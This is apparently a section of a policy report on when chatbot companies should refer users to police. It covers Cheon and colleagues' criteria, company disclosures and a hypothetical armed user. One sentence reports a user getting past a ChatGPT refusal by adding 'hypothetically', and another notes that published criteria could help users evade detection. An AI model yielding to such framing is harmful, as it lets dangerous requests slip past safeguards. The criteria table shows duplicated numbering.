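In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) makes nineteen recommendations to companies, courts, regulators and legislators about the legal status of chatbot conversations. According to Cheon and colleagues, he criticises companies for deciding privately, and on a large scale, whom to report to police under an emergency exception that lawmakers designed for email. He also objects that companies mostly don't reveal their criteria, how many people they report or how often they are wrong.

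Publishing the criteria could help dangerous users avoid detection. Van Rootselaar got past one of ChatGPT's refusals by adding the word "hypothetically". Cheon and colleagues therefore propose that companies publish the facts that decide a referral, such as a target, a weapon or a date, but not how the detector works. A careful attacker could still use the published criteria to avoid detection, for example by not naming a target, but he could already do so by not telling a chatbot anything.

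Error rates are harder to publish, because a police visit that finds no weapon may still have prevented an attack. If police told companies the outcome of each report, companies could at least count how many led to an arrest, medical help or no action.

### Eight criteria for a justified referral

Cheon and colleagues published the most detailed proposal in October 2026. They start from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a disclosure should follow the norms of the setting where someone first shared the information. A patient expects her doctor to tell a specialist about her illness, but not to tell her employer. Nissenbaum describes any flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions under which it moves. If any of these changes, someone has to justify the flow again.

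The study divides a police referral into five stages:

1. Conversation: the user writes to the chatbot to get a reply.
2. Detection: the company's software searches the messages for danger.
3. Review: an employee reads the flagged messages to decide whether to refer them.
4. Referral: police receive some or all of the conversation, perhaps with account details.
5. Subsequent use: prosecutors and courts use it as evidence, so its purpose changes from preventing harm to punishment.

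Cheon and colleagues compare every stage with the original conversation rather than with the stage before it. Otherwise, a series of small, reasonable steps could take a confession from a private conversation to a courtroom without anyone having to justify the move as a whole.

They then set eight criteria. A referral can't be justified if it fails a "required" criterion. If it fails a "presumptive" one, it needs a narrow exception that the company has disclosed in advance. A "recommended" criterion adds protection but isn't essential.

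| Criterion | Strength | Basis in US law |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | HIPAA, Stored Communications Act, California's therapist rules |
| 2. Imminent harm | Presumptive | The same three, in some form |
| 3. Identifiable person, place or group at risk | Presumptive | California's therapist rules |
| 4. Decision based on facts in the conversation | Required | All three |
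| 4. Human review, and deciding factors published in advance | Required | None |
| 5. Police told only of risks to others | Recommended | None |
| 6. Only necessary information sent, and its types disclosed | Required | HIPAA, Stored Communications Act |
| 7. Separate control over using the conversation itself to punish the user (a task for the state) | Recommended | Rules on addiction treatment records |
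| 8. Criteria and procedures disclosed in advance | Required | HIPAA |
| 8. User told after the risk has passed | Recommended | None |

Cheon and colleagues based the strength of each criterion partly on how far three existing rules agree and partly on their own moral judgement. All three rules require imminence in some form, but Cheon and colleagues make it only presumptive. They make human review indispensable even though none of the rules requires it. **Mandatory human review is therefore their own proposal, not an existing duty under US law.** Someone who rejects it could still accept most of the other criteria.

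The exception to the imminence requirement also applies when the target is unknown. It allows a company to refer a user to police when there is concrete evidence of the means and preparations for an attack, and a human has confirmed that the user intends to attack and could realistically do so. Without this exception, a company could not refer a user who had bought a gun and scouted locations but had not chosen a day. For other worrying users, the study recommends warnings, account restrictions and directions to counselling.

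### What 27 documents revealed

Cheon and colleagues also read 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI to see how far the companies disclose these conditions. OpenAI was the only company whose documents limited referrals to imminent risks to life or physical safety, and the only one to state that people decide whether to refer. No company required an identifiable target, specified which facts decide a referral, or promised to tell users afterwards, though five of the six have a principle of notifying users when a government asks for their data.

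OpenAI's good result depends on which of its documents takes priority. Its safety notice sets narrow conditions, but its later privacy policy allows sharing with governments for much broader reasons, including to protect property. The evaluators first gave priority to the broad provisions, then decided that the specific notice should take priority. On their first reading, no company had narrowed its referrals. OpenAI could settle this by adding one sentence to its privacy policy.

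Three of the authors independently judged eight points for each company, making 48 judgements. All three agreed on 40 of them (83%), and on 41 (85%) after reconsidering seven in light of the rule about priority. They decided the rest by majority. Some judgements were easy, such as noting that a document never mentions telling users afterwards. On the three points that divided them (severity, advance notice and limits on the information sent), they were unanimous in only 11 of 18 judgements. Their agreement shows that they applied the same guidelines consistently, but it does not show that the guidelines were right.

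The documents may not match what companies do. Anthropic's documents mention only a "good-faith belief" and don't commit the company to human review, yet an employee read the Lee County messages before Anthropic reported them. The study can't show whether Anthropic normally does this.

### One conversation under the rival rules

The four proposals that contain something like a rule differ on nearly every point.

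| | Bill C-34 | Article 18 | Lior | Cheon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The company's own, if any | Suspicion of a crime threatening life or safety | A serious and credible threat, after a flag and human review | Serious harm, normally imminent and with an identifiable target |
| Who decides | The company | The company | The company, then a court if someone sues | A human reviewer at the company |
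| Recipient | Police, if the company chooses | Police or judicial authorities | Authorities or an emergency contact | Police, for risks to others |
| Information sent | Not fixed | All that is relevant | Not fixed | The minimum necessary |
| Notice to users | A published plan | None under Article 18 | Not fixed | Criteria in advance, and ideally a message afterwards |
| Penalty for silence | None | A fine | Damages | None |

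Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has bought a rifle and practised with it. He writes that he is sick of being treated as nobody and that "they'll all find out". He mentions no name, place or date. The software flags the conversation, and a reviewer reads it the next morning.

Under Bill C-34, the chatbot should already have directed him to a crisis service if his words express an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, but it isn't clear that they do. Either way, the company may call the police but doesn't have to.

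If Article 18 applies and the reviewer suspects that an attack is likely, the company must report the user, even though she doesn't know where or when the attack would happen. The company must also hand over everything relevant, which could include months of earlier messages about his state of mind.

Under Lior's proposal, a court that requires an identifiable victim would find no duty, while a court that requires only foreseeable violence might find a duty. The company might close his account in the hope of satisfying either court, but that would leave him armed and unobserved, as Van Rootselaar was after the ban.

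Under Diab's approach, the decision depends on the protocol the company has agreed with the government. A screening body could look for facts the reviewer doesn't have. It might find that the user has a hunting licence and no history of violence, or that his former wife has a restraining order against him.

Cheon and colleagues would normally rule out a referral because there is no target or date. The rifle and the practice satisfy part of their exception, and an attack is realistically possible. But the reviewer can't confirm from "they'll all find out" that he intends to attack, so she should not call the police. She could call them if he had written that he was going to shoot people in a crowd somewhere. The exception is little help when the intention is in doubt, though it works well when the intention is clear and only details are missing.

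US law could prevent a referral even when a reviewer has met every condition that Cheon and colleagues set. If the Stored Communications Act applies, its emergency exception requires a good-faith belief that the danger calls for disclosure without delay. If the date is missing, the attack could be months away or tonight. A reviewer who honestly thought the attacker would wait until spring could not use the exception.

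If he then named his former workplace, the target would be identifiable. Lior's duty would be much easier to establish, and Cheon and colleagues' exception would need to cover only the missing date. Bill C-34 would still not require a call to police.

None of these rules requires anyone to ask the user what he meant, although his answer could settle whether to tell police. The chatbot could ask while he was still typing, but it would be questioning him on behalf of people who might report him, and it should tell him so. A crisis worker could ask more naturally. Section 51 of Bill C-34 would put him in touch with one, but it doesn't specify what the worker should do if he says he means to use the rifle.
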